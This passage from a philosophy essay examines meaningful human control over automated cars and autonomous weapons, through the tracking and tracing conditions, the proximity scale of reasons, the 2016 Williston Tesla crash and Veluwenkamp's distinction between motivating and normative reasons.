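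The verdict is hard to reconcile with the wording of the condition, which refers to *moral* reasons *relevant* in the circumstances. The hope of gaining an advantage by unlawful killing is hardly a moral reason in the usual sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count legislators' reasons, and the weapon fails the condition when judged by those. They also argue that the robots of their day are not under meaningful human control when they attack unsupervised, partly because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. Yet a weapon with this same defect apparently meets the condition if someone exploits the defect on purpose.

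The verdict seems to rest on responsibility. The commander is so clearly guilty that it would be strange to describe the weapon as out of control. One can accept that judgement without calling her reasons moral if one separates two claims that the condition combines. The commander controls the weapon, in that it does what she intends and she is responsible for it, but the weapon does not track the reasons that ought to govern its use. Whether a law or design standard should require such control, such tracking, or both is a further choice, but a state that wants to prevent war crimes needs both.

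### Changing the road instead of the car

A designer can improve tracking without improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers could try to make it better at recognising them and predicting their movements, or a road authority could give automated vehicles their own lanes, so that the car never meets the situations it cannot handle. With separate lanes, the system as a whole, which includes the road, responds adequately to the reason for protecting cyclists.

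The limits that negotiators later drafted on the area, duration and target types of autonomous weapons apply the same idea to war. The idea works only while the environment stays as the designers arranged it. The car in the separate lane would still fail to react properly to a child who climbed over the barrier, just as the snow classifier would still fail with a husky that ran out into the snow. Whether this counts against the system depends on how likely such a failure is and how much harm it would do. A fence along a motorway may make the failure unlikely enough to accept, but a painted line in a city street does not.

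Separate lanes also take space from other people. If a city closes a street to cyclists so that automated cars can use it safely, the cars no longer endanger cyclists there, but the cyclists have to take another route. Their interest in using the street is also a human reason, and the cars could have a good safety record even if nobody had considered that interest.

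## Tracing: a person who understands the system and answers for it (2018)

A system can respond to human reasons even if nobody behind it knows what it can do or expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a brainwashed person, and their second condition for meaningful human control, tracing, rules it out. The condition combines the ownership part of guidance control with an older idea about how blame can be traced to earlier actions.

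### The drunk driver

Suppose a man drinks heavily at a party, drives home and hits a pedestrian because he is too drunk to brake or steer properly. At the wheel he has little of the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, but he had both at the party. He chose to drink, knowing that he would drive home and that drunk drivers can hurt people. His responsibility for the accident traces back to that choice.

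Timpe (2011) points out in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that philosophers on both sides of the free will debate rely on tracing. Without it, a driver who was drunk enough could escape blame for an accident. Tracing can also clear a driver whose tea was secretly drugged by a stranger, because responsibility traces back to the stranger. The philosopher F. M. Kamm reasons similarly about a well-known example in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and threatens to kill them all if he refuses. Responsibility traces back to the captain, who left Jim with only terrible options. An operator whose console offers only bad options is in a position rather like Jim's, and the console's designers may be responsible for it.

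### The pilot's duty to check

In the drunk driver case, tracing connects two moments in one person's life. An accident with an automated system usually involves several people, as well as machines that make their own selections. To extend tracing to such accidents, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used an example van den Hoven had discussed before.

Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems that coordinate rapidly when two aircraft come dangerously close and make the planes swerve to safety. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but may override it in some cases, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. If a pilot ought to override the system but finds that the cockpit has no way to do so, there is nothing the pilot can do at that moment.

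Van den Hoven argues that the pilot had a duty before the flight to check whether the cockpit would allow them to do what they ought to do, or to have others check it for them. A pilot who could have checked and did not is responsible for the collision, much as the drunk driver is responsible for his. Van den Hoven calls this duty a meta-task responsibility. Besides flying, the pilot has to make sure that they will be able to fly responsibly.

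But no pilot can examine a whole airliner, so pilots depend on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, who have their own duty to make sure the pilot can do what the job demands. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to one of them, or to designers who did not properly understand what they were building. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult, which they could meet by providing a test mode, for example, or a manual that states when the override will not work. This duty is presumably heavier when the user has less help. An airline employs mechanics, but someone who buys a delivery robot for a shop has only what the manufacturer tells them.

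### The condition

A system satisfies the tracing condition if at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it meets both of these requirements:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects, given the role they occupy.

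The tracing condition applies before any accident, unlike the question of the drunk driver's responsibility, which arises only after he has hit someone. An inspector could therefore ask, on the day a system enters service, whether there is a person who understands it and answers for it.

The person may be anywhere in the chain, from the designer to the user. Taken literally, this means a designer who understood everything and accepted full responsibility could still satisfy the condition after leaving the company, when they could no longer do anything about the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can hardly want this, because they also write that the chain must always include people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. The condition makes more sense if it must be met continuously, so that it fails when the last person who meets it leaves.

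### Programmers who know and commanders who answer

Putting both requirements on the same person makes the condition hard to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine an autonomous weapon that nobody intends to misuse. The programmers know exactly how limited it is, but do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. No one both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it, so they conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

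The example also shows that the definition is ambiguous. The programmers are surely in a position to understand that others may blame them, even if they have not thought of it. If that is enough, they meet both requirements and the weapon is under control. The verdict that nobody satisfies the condition must therefore depend on what the programmers actually believe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to favour this stricter reading elsewhere too, when they write that a weapon may be out of control if commanders do not see its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty.

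The stricter reading suits the purpose of preventing harm, since a programmer who could have realised that he was answerable, but did not, will not warn anyone. It is too strict for assigning blame afterwards. It would excuse people because they had never thought of themselves as answerable, a problem that Fischer and Ravizza's account already had. One could fairly blame these programmers for not telling the commanders about the weapon's limits, or blame the officials for putting it into service without training anyone. The gap in responsibility may therefore be smaller than it first appears, although nobody was in control when the weapon was used.

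### Asaro, Roorda and the general's task

The tracing condition counts against both sides in the dispute over whether a human must approve each attack. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He applied this to whole systems, so a surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile elsewhere could together form an autonomous weapon. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, held that the machines do not need to make the law's distinctions themselves. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reconstruct his reasoning, commanders who follow the targeting procedure will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they use it anywhere else, they do so consciously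 and culpably, so responsibility traces to them.

The second step works only if the commander was able to tell that the circumstances were unsuitable. To show how much this demands, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Before using an autonomous drone, according to Saxon, a general would have to consider:

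- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of a weapon that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with international humanitarian law in that particular battlespace;
- whether the mission or the expected conditions call for closer human supervision;
- whether the general or her staff could deactivate it immediately;
- how robust its software is, and in particular whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
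- how much technical, operational and legal training its operators or monitors have.

Several of these questions concern software and security, which few generals have studied. An official procedure can require a commander to answer all six, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders could do so properly. They add that people who depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A commander may therefore follow the procedure exactly without understanding the weapon, or may hold the computer responsible for what the weapon does.

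Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to relying on planning for a different reason. Under what they call the Dutch approach, commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. This is of little help with targets of opportunity, which appear after planning, and they find it deeply problematic where there are many civilians. They also reject the opposite solution, a single strict rule for every weapon and every use. Some participants in the debate looked to what armies already do for an answer. Ekelhof noted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) that participants in the debate assumed humans do exercise control over existing weapons, and usually considered only the operator and the weapon during use. Existing practice is a poor standard for new weapons if commanders already understand too little about some of the weapons they use.

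The tracing condition implies, contrary to Asaro, that a decision close in time to the attack is not enough if the operator misunderstands what the weapon will do. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later framework for weapons, also bases control first of all on the operator's knowledge of the system.

Yet this reply answers only part of Asaro's argument. He bases the duty on the human rights to life and to due process, and holds that a person owes those under attack a considered and informed decision before taking a life. A commander could understand a weapon perfectly, and accept all the blame for what it does, without having considered whether any particular person may be killed. The tracing condition can ensure that someone is responsible for such a death, but it does not require the decision that Asaro thinks due process demands.

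### Preventing harm

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame after an accident. A person who understands a system can notice when it is about to be used where it will fail, and has a motive to stop that use if they expect to answer for the result. In a recent restatement, Baum and colleagues go further, describing the task as closing a control gap by building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

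The argument about motive is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not test. Expecting blame can also make people conceal faults or spend their time documenting their own innocence. Whether answerability makes a system safer probably depends on whether engineers are thanked or reprimanded for reporting defects.

Tracking already involves designing both the device and its surroundings, such as separate lanes for automated cars. Tracing also involves designing the social and institutional practices through which people learn what a system can do and what their own role is. With assisted cruise control, engineers must first decide which driving tasks to give to the computer. Somebody then has to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do the remaining tasks when needed. If they are not, it is unreasonable to expect it of them, and the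 remedy may include new forms of training and licensing. New liability rules alone are not enough, because they do not teach drivers what the car cannot detect.

### Vargas's objection

Tracing works well for the drunk driver because everyone knows what alcohol does to driving. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that in many other cases the person did not know enough at the earlier moment. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 decides to behave like the boys who seem popular with girls. He succeeds and becomes thoroughly rude. Years later, as a middle manager, he has to dismiss a group of long-serving employees and does so very insensitively. Vargas supposes that by then Jeff's character is so fixed that he no longer has the necessary control over his behavior. Jeff still seems blameworthy, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those dismissals. Vargas concluded that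 philosophers must give up tracing, refine their account of the knowledge that responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

The developers of a learning machine are in a similar position. They freely start a process but cannot foresee the particular action it will take years later, which is why Matthias thought nobody could be responsible for that action.

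Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, replied that it was enough that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly if he became rude; he did not need to foresee the dismissals. By the same reasoning, a developer has to foresee only that a car will sometimes misjudge large pale objects, not that it will mistake one white lorry for the sky on a certain afternoon. They also discuss another of Vargas's characters, a mother on her first visit to Florida who freezes in terror when an alligator attacks her small son. If she is to blame at all, they think, it is because she never asked about the local wildlife before the trip. The pilot who skips the preflight check is at fault for the same reason.

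The difficulty with this reply is deciding how general the foreseen outcome may be. Any developer can foresee that something will go wrong someday, and if that were enough, developers would be responsible for everything that did. Timpe proposes a standard that depends on both the probability and the gravity of the harm. He imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station, one with watches borrowed from passers-by and the other with glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but the second has to think much harder about that risk. Similarly, if a parcel sorter and a weapon each misidentified one object in 10,000, the sorter's makers might reasonably ignore the chance of an error, while the weapon's makers could not.

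Timpe also holds people responsible when they are to blame for their ignorance. He suggests, without fully defending it, that a person's ignorance may be blameworthy only if most people in similar circumstances would have known. This test is too lenient for new technology. If every firm in an industry neglects to test its cars in low winter sun, most developers will not know how the cars behave in it, and under this test none of them would be at fault.

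*More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) presents a harder case. Its character Greg never decides to become any particular sort of person. At a new school he gradually picks up the disdainful manners of the popular pupils, and as an adult he recommends needlessly deep job cuts because he no longer notices the interests of people he considers beneath him. Shabo goes through twelve moments in Greg's life and finds none at which the danger should have been obvious to Greg. Shabo tentatively suggests that responsibility can build up over many free actions even though it can't be traced to any one of them.

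A product that changes through hundreds of small updates could have the same kind of history, with no update that anyone had reason to worry about. But unlike Greg, the company that makes it can require a review of the whole product before release and after a certain number of changes, and oblige a named person to ask what the product has become. This is the best reply to Vargas where automation is concerned. He was writing about how to judge lives already lived, which may lack a moment when the person had both the choice and the relevant knowledge. The tracing condition sets a requirement for systems that people are still building, so they can make sure such a moment exists.

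Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Matt King, whose view Flummer discusses in *In Defense of Tracing*, argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like the drunk driver are responsible. Murray replies in *The Place of the Trace* that theories based on control cannot explain certain kinds of negligence without tracing. The disagreement matters little for automated systems, because on either view the pilot who neglected the check has done something wrong.

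### Knowledge spread over a team

The tracing condition's requirement that one person understand the system might also seem to rule out nearly all complex products, because most depend on knowledge divided among several people. For example, a delivery robot might have three engineers. One knows that its camera works badly when the sun is low, another that it needs twice the usual distance to stop on wet paving, and the third that its route passes a school at the hour when children go home. Together they know enough to foresee an accident on a bright winter afternoon after rain, but none of them can foresee it alone.

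The responsible person can be "in a position to understand" the robot without knowing how its camera works, just as the pilot need not be able to build an avoidance system. They need to know that the robot should stay off that street on such afternoons, and others can supply this conclusion, as inspectors check an aircraft on the pilot's behalf. This requires that engineers be obliged to report the limits they find, and that someone have the job of putting the reports together, with enough time to ask questions and the authority to keep the robot indoors. If that person does not bother to ask, their ignorance is no excuse. In the example nobody has this job, and only luck would bring the three facts together in time, so the verdict that the robot is not under meaningful human control seems correct.

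The 2021 paper *Meaningful human control* applies the requirement to a "person or persons". Under this wording, a safety board whose members pool their knowledge could meet it. But the understanding and the responsibility must not be split between different people, or the programmers and commanders would together meet the requirement too.

Sometimes nobody has the missing knowledge, as when two components interact in a way that no test has revealed. Someone can still know that the interaction is untested and decide whether to accept the risk. Accepting it may be reasonable for a parcel sorter but indefensible for a weapon. That decision again requires real authority. A company would not satisfy the tracing condition by appointing a safety officer who never sees the test results and cannot stop a release, even though that officer would be easy to blame after an accident.

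## The driver, the regulator and society as controllers of one car (2019 to 2022)

Even a person who understands an automated car and is responsible for it needs to know whose wishes the car should follow. A driver may want to go faster than the law allows, on a road the manufacturer did not design the system for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required the car to respond to the relevant human reasons, but did not say whose reasons those are. Giulio Mecacci, another Delft philosopher, and Santoni de Sio addressed this question in a paper published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They feared that engineers given a vague set of "relevant" reasons would choose among them arbitrarily. So they ordered the reasons, from a driver's immediate intention to brake to the norms of a whole society, and applied the result to dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or hand over to an automated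 system.

### Three levels of driving

They started from a model that traffic engineers already used. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels of task. At the strategic level, drivers plan the trip. At the tactical level, they perform manoeuvres such as overtaking or turning at a junction. At the operational level, they steer, brake and accelerate from moment to moment. Each level constrains the one below it, so deciding to leave the motorway at the next exit leads the driver to change lanes, and therefore to turn the wheel.

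Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned this model into a definition of control. An agent controls a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control when it responds to none of them. The definition suits partly automated cars, because software can take over the lower levels while the driver keeps the strategic one. But it is undemanding, because someone who enters an address and falls asleep would still be in control. The car goes where they planned, even if they have no idea how it gets there. The definition also allows software to be a controller, because the car's movements correspond to the software's operations as closely as they would to a driver's. Only people can be responsible for a crash, so a definition that treats people and software alike cannot be used to identify a responsibility gap.

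This criticism applies more to anyone who would use Michon's levels to decide who is in control than to Michon, who was describing what drivers do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say it is unclear how far the levels correspond to control in general. The weakness matters in practice because a manufacturer could use the definition to claim that the driver controls almost any car with a destination menu.

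### The proximity scale

To get beyond the individual driver, they turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Elizabeth Anscombe had observed in *Intention* (1957) that intentions can be at different distances from an action. A person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the further intention of stealing something, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything yet. Michael Bratman later explained that intentions about the future are usually parts of larger plans, which people do not reconsider at every moment and which limit what else they can sensibly intend. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman, called intentions for the present "proximal" and intentions for later "distal".

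Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that rules and norms, which do not belong to any one person's plans, are also reasons for action because they coordinate behaviour in much the same way as plans do. A driver who keeps to the right may be avoiding an oncoming van, following the route home and obeying the law, all with one movement of the wheel. Philosophers call this the accordion effect, because the explanation of an action can expand to include more reasons or contract to include fewer.

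The proximity scale orders these reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Intentions to steer, brake or accelerate are at the proximal end. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further away, and laws and social norms are further still. Michon's operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks to distal ones, but his model leaves out the reasons of anyone outside the car. The scale is continuous, so designers can divide it into as many classes as they need.

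Timing and complexity determine how proximal or distal a reason is. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are usually more complex, in that they affect the car only through simpler reasons closer to its behaviour. The order of the reasons matters, not the number of minutes between a reason and the movement. An operator on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle turns about 14 minutes later. People can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, a train passenger intends to reach a certain town at a certain time but has no intentions about braking.

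Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, and a reason that is distant in time is not always complex. A speed limit may be decades old, which makes it distal, but it is a simple instruction that applies to the accelerator every second. A driver's plan to visit three customers and be home for dinner is much more complex and only a few hours old. Interviews with specialists in automated driving suggest that this kind of overlap is common. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found that the reasons relevant to a manoeuvre ranged from normative to operational and often applied simultaneously. The scale is therefore too imprecise for measurement and is best used as a checklist of whom and what to consider.

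### Companies, states and societies as controllers

Each kind of reason has typical holders. Drivers hold most of the proximal ones, while governments express theirs through laws that constrain the plans of everyone on the road. From this, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that several agents can control the same system at once, and that a company, a state or a whole society can be among them. Their reasoning has four steps:

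1. Under the tracking condition, agents control a system if its behaviour responds to their reasons. They do not have to operate it.
2. Traffic lights, signs, laws and customs reflect the reasons of the people and institutions that made them.
3. A car that responds to a traffic light or a law therefore responds to those reasons.
4. So the road authority, the legislature or the society is, to that extent, one of the car's controllers.

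This is their largest step beyond the 2018 account, which already allowed that a car might follow the legislators' reasons rather than its driver's. The step also explains how humans could have more control over a car while driving it less, because control no longer has to depend on the person in the front seat.

The second step is easier to accept for some institutions than for others. Unlike a society's driving customs, a legislature has a procedure for deciding what it wants and for changing its mind. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit by 10 miles per hour, but parliament has kept the limit, it is unclear which speed reflects society's reasons. Some laws also remain in force long after the reasons for them have disappeared. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge in a footnote that their view allows for the idea of shared or collective intentions, but they don't discuss the large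 philosophical literature on it.

Tracing is even harder to extend to a society, which cannot understand a car's sensors or expect blame for a crash as a person can. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) leaves open whether the people who satisfy the tracing condition must be the ones whose reasons the system tracks. If they can be different people, parliament's reasons could govern the car's speed while an engineer or a licensing official understands the car and answers for it. Collective control would then be compatible with individual responsibility, but one could not infer who will answer for a crash from a car's obedience to society's rules.

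### The Tesla crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means that it could steer and control the car's speed but the driver had to supervise it constantly.

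Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already analysed the case in terms of tracing. The driver may have had no training in supervising a partly automated car, and may have misjudged its abilities and his own. The name "Autopilot" may have encouraged him to expect too much. The company knew the system's limits but assigned responsibility to drivers in its terms and conditions. This separated knowledge from responsibility, as with the programmers and commanders of the imagined weapon.

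Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the proximity scale to ask what the car was tracking. It responded well to the driver's proximal reasons. It would have turned if he had turned the wheel, and stopped if he had braked in time. He could switch the automation on, and take over again by touching the wheel or the pedals. In a vintage car, this would have been enough. But he had handed over the steering and braking, and he also wanted to reach his destination alive. The car was not designed to detect that these two reasons had come into conflict. It did not detect the lorry or, in their account, that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it could not slow down and stop safely on his behalf. The driver had stopped pursuing his general plan himself, and the car did not reliably carry it out for him, which they call a control gap.

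The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), supports most of this analysis but corrects one part of it. The car did have a routine for an unresponsive driver. If he ignored two visual warnings and two chimes, the car would brake to a stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. But touching the steering wheel restarted the sequence. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the first visual warning seven times and sounded the first chime after six of them, but never went further in the sequence.

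So the car had a way to serve the driver's wish to arrive safely, but it relied on the wrong signal. It measured force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to register. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is a visual task and people can touch a wheel without looking at the road. The car used hands on the wheel as a sign of attention because they usually accompany it, much as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow.

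The scale also reveals failures that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not discuss. The manufacturer's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but this road had ordinary junctions. The car could identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, yet it did not enforce the restriction and would have accepted speeds of up to 90 miles per hour there. It did not enforce the state's speed limit either. Nearly two minutes before the crash, the driver set the speed to 74 in a 65 zone, and the car complied. The car followed only the driver's most recent instruction, and not the reasons of the manufacturer or the state.

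The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that the system's design contributed by allowing him to disengage for so long. The crash shows that a system can fail to track important reasons without malfunctioning. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a defect investigation that covered 43,781 cars and closed in January 2017, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect in the design of the crash avoidance systems. No manufacturer it asked had designed emergency braking for traffic crossing the car's path. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway.

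### More automation and more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the crash that, contrary to the usual assumption, more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control. More automation can increase it, provided that the automation makes the system respond better to the relevant human reasons. A car that recognised crossing lorries, or pulled over when it noticed that its driver had stopped watching, would do more by itself than the Tesla did and also more of what its driver wanted.

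The conclusion follows if control means responsiveness to reasons, and the crash is good evidence for it. The car took over the steering and speed but left the driver to watch for danger. People are bad at monitoring automation, as the NTSB noted from earlier research, so requiring him to supervise added a human presence but little control. A white paper from Delft University of Technology calls it one-sided to always hold the driver responsible, and questions whether this practice can last once people expect to read a newspaper in the car.

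But less automation could have closed the same gap. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent people from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. If Autopilot had not been available on that highway, the driver would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road. Tesla's update of September 2016 shortened the time before a warning and locked drivers out of Autopilot for up to an hour after repeated warnings, but still let them use it on any road with adequate lane markings. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, in which another Tesla with partial automation hit a semitrailer at a junction and one person died.

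The claim about automation also concerns only tracking. A more capable car may respond to more reasons while fewer people understand how it does so, which would weaken tracing. A manufacturer that adds a function to serve the driver's plans must therefore make sure someone knows when the function will fail.

### The two rules and the stories of Lucy and John

A car that responds to several people's reasons needs a way to deal with conflicts between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm that uses the scale:

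1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

The system compares each reason with those further along the scale and blocks it if they conflict. It then acts on the nearest remaining reason. Two fictional drivers illustrate the rules.

Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She dislikes the autopilot and steers the car herself. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck she hasn't seen. She stops in a safe spot to see what has happened. John comes along the same road after a long day at work, with the autopilot on. His car slows down and starts to pull over. He knows he has a duty to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The steering wheel goes loose and the pedals stop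 working. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help.

| Driver | Reason | Holder | Place on the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Keep going straight ahead | Lucy | Most proximal | Followed until the wreck, then blocked |
| Lucy | Drive the car herself | Lucy | Between the other two | Followed, except during the swerve |
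| Lucy | Get home safely | Lucy | Distal | Followed throughout |
| John | Accelerate past the wreck | John | Most proximal | Blocked |
| John | Go home | John | Distal | Blocked for now |
| John | Stop and help the victims | The state, through a legal duty to rescue | Most distal | Followed |

Before Lucy reaches the wreck, none of her reasons conflict, so under the second rule the car follows her steering. At the wreck, going straight on would defeat her plan to get home safely, so the first rule prevents it and the car acts on her plan. Once the car has passed the wreck, the conflict is over and she steers again. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the ban would have overridden her wish to drive manually from the start, because it would be more distal than any of her own reasons.

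Pressing the accelerator and going home both conflict with John's duty to rescue, so the rules block both and leave only the duty. His case differs morally from Lucy's. Her car overrides one of her intentions to serve another of her intentions, and she would probably be grateful, whereas John's car overrides everything he wants that night for the sake of strangers.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking is a property of the whole system, so even if no car can recognise a plan, a duty and a conflict between them, people or a well-chosen design can do so. In the Williston crash, for example, a map-based lock that kept Autopilot off roads with junctions would have served the driver's wish to arrive safely without any software that understood it.

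The rules have a flaw, however, when a distal reason is itself blocked. Suppose a driver wants to stop at a viewpoint but also plans to be home by six, which she can now do only by breaking the speed limit. The first rule blocks the stop because it conflicts with her plan, and blocks the plan because it conflicts with the law. A plan that has itself been blocked therefore still prevents the car from stopping. A designer can fix this by starting with the most distal reason and letting a reason block others only if it has not been blocked itself. The outcomes for Lucy and John stay the same.

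### Distance is not importance

A more serious problem is that the rules treat more distal reasons as more important. A law is further removed from the act of driving than a driver's wish, but this alone does not make it a better reason. If a government confined an ethnic minority to one district after dark, a car that turned round when a family tried to drive out would be behaving correctly under the two rules, because the law is a more distal reason than the family's wish to leave.

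Emergencies cause trouble even where the laws are just. For example, a father may be driving to hospital on an empty road at night with a child who cannot breathe. He wants to exceed the speed limit, but the car holds him to it. If the law allows exceptions for emergencies, his wish does not really conflict with it. But the right result then comes from the exception, which somebody had to write into the system after judging that the child's life mattered more than the limit.

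Another reply is that protecting life is more distal than any speed limit, since the limit exists to protect life. But people can find a distant and general value behind almost any reason. The father can appeal to life, while the traffic authority can appeal to the rule of law or to the lives of other road users. This is the accordion effect again. A reason's place on the scale depends on how broadly someone describes it, and so does the algorithm's answer, so the scale cannot settle which reason should take priority.

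Proximal reasons can also reflect what someone has just seen, an advantage that the rules do not take into account. A driver who brakes hard on a motorway because a mattress has fallen off a van is responding to a fact that no traffic law or travel plan could have included. Lucy's most proximal intention, however, did not deserve priority, because she lacked a fact that the car had. In both cases, the reason based on better information should take priority, wherever it is on the scale.

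Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the algorithm only as an example. They say that it seems to favour safety over individual freedom and flexibility, and that another policy could give priority to some proximal reasons and leave more control to the user. They add that they are not campaigning for cars that force people to stop at accidents, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons to track. This answers the charge that they confuse distance with importance, but it leaves the designer to set the priorities. The scale only helps the designer list the reasons and their holders and state openly which take priority, so that a regulator can object.

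### Motivating and normative reasons

The scale also inherits an ambiguity in the word "reason". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguished motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration on which a person acts, and on an influential account by Donald Davidson it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason.

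This distinction is different from the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be mistaken about whether turning right will get her off the motorway (proximal) or whether going to bed early will help her career (distal). According to Veluwenkamp, the intentions, plans, values and norms on the proximity scale are not strictly reasons, so an engineer would not know what the car has to follow. He found the word "reason" used just as loosely elsewhere. For example, a study of truck platoons by Simeon Calvert and colleagues counted any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour as a reason.

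Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons. He bases this on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, from which the tracking condition came. On that account, someone with an irresistible addiction lacks guidance control. Yet an addict who takes a drug responds to motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it. She cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as her health or her job. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would have full control. So if the tracking condition owes its plausibility to this theory, it must require systems to respond to normative reasons.

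The argument convincingly explains where the condition came from, and it fits the original wording, which referred to moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It also implies that a weapon fails the condition when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, even though she is plainly responsible for the attack.

Veluwenkamp also considers an objection from philosophers who think that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Some of them mean the motivations the person would have under ideal conditions, such as full information. He replies that even on this view, it would be a mistake for a system to track what people actually want. Others tie reasons to actual motivations and accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to behave morally. In response to them, he claims only to have shown that meaningful human control rests on an assumption about reasons.

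The wreck in the fog is a normative reason for Lucy to swerve, whether or not she knows about it. A car that tracks motivating reasons has to reach the same result indirectly, through her wish to get home safely. John acknowledges that he has a normative reason to stop, but it does not move him. When his steering wheel goes loose, the car is imposing the state's reasons on him under the motivating reading, whereas under the normative reading it is responding to a reason he himself has, though he may not find that reassuring.

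### Who is responsible if everyone has the same reason

In the second half of his paper, Veluwenkamp argues that the normative reading creates a problem for anyone who uses tracking to decide who is responsible. Moral philosophers distinguish agent-relative reasons, which depend on who has them, from agent-neutral reasons, which are the same for everyone. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would create a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could create as much has an equally strong reason to go. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are of the agent-neutral kind. Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

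1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise by separating the worry that no one is responsible from the worry that we cannot know who is. A weapon that always minimised casualties might serve an admirable aim, but if it killed someone unjustly, that aim would not help a court identify the responsible person. For the second premise he cites supporters of the theory. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying the holders of reasons helps determine who controls a system, and Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible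 to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. The third premise holds because an operator and a designer would have the same reason to prevent a crash, so a car that responded to this reason would track both of them equally, and everyone else as well.

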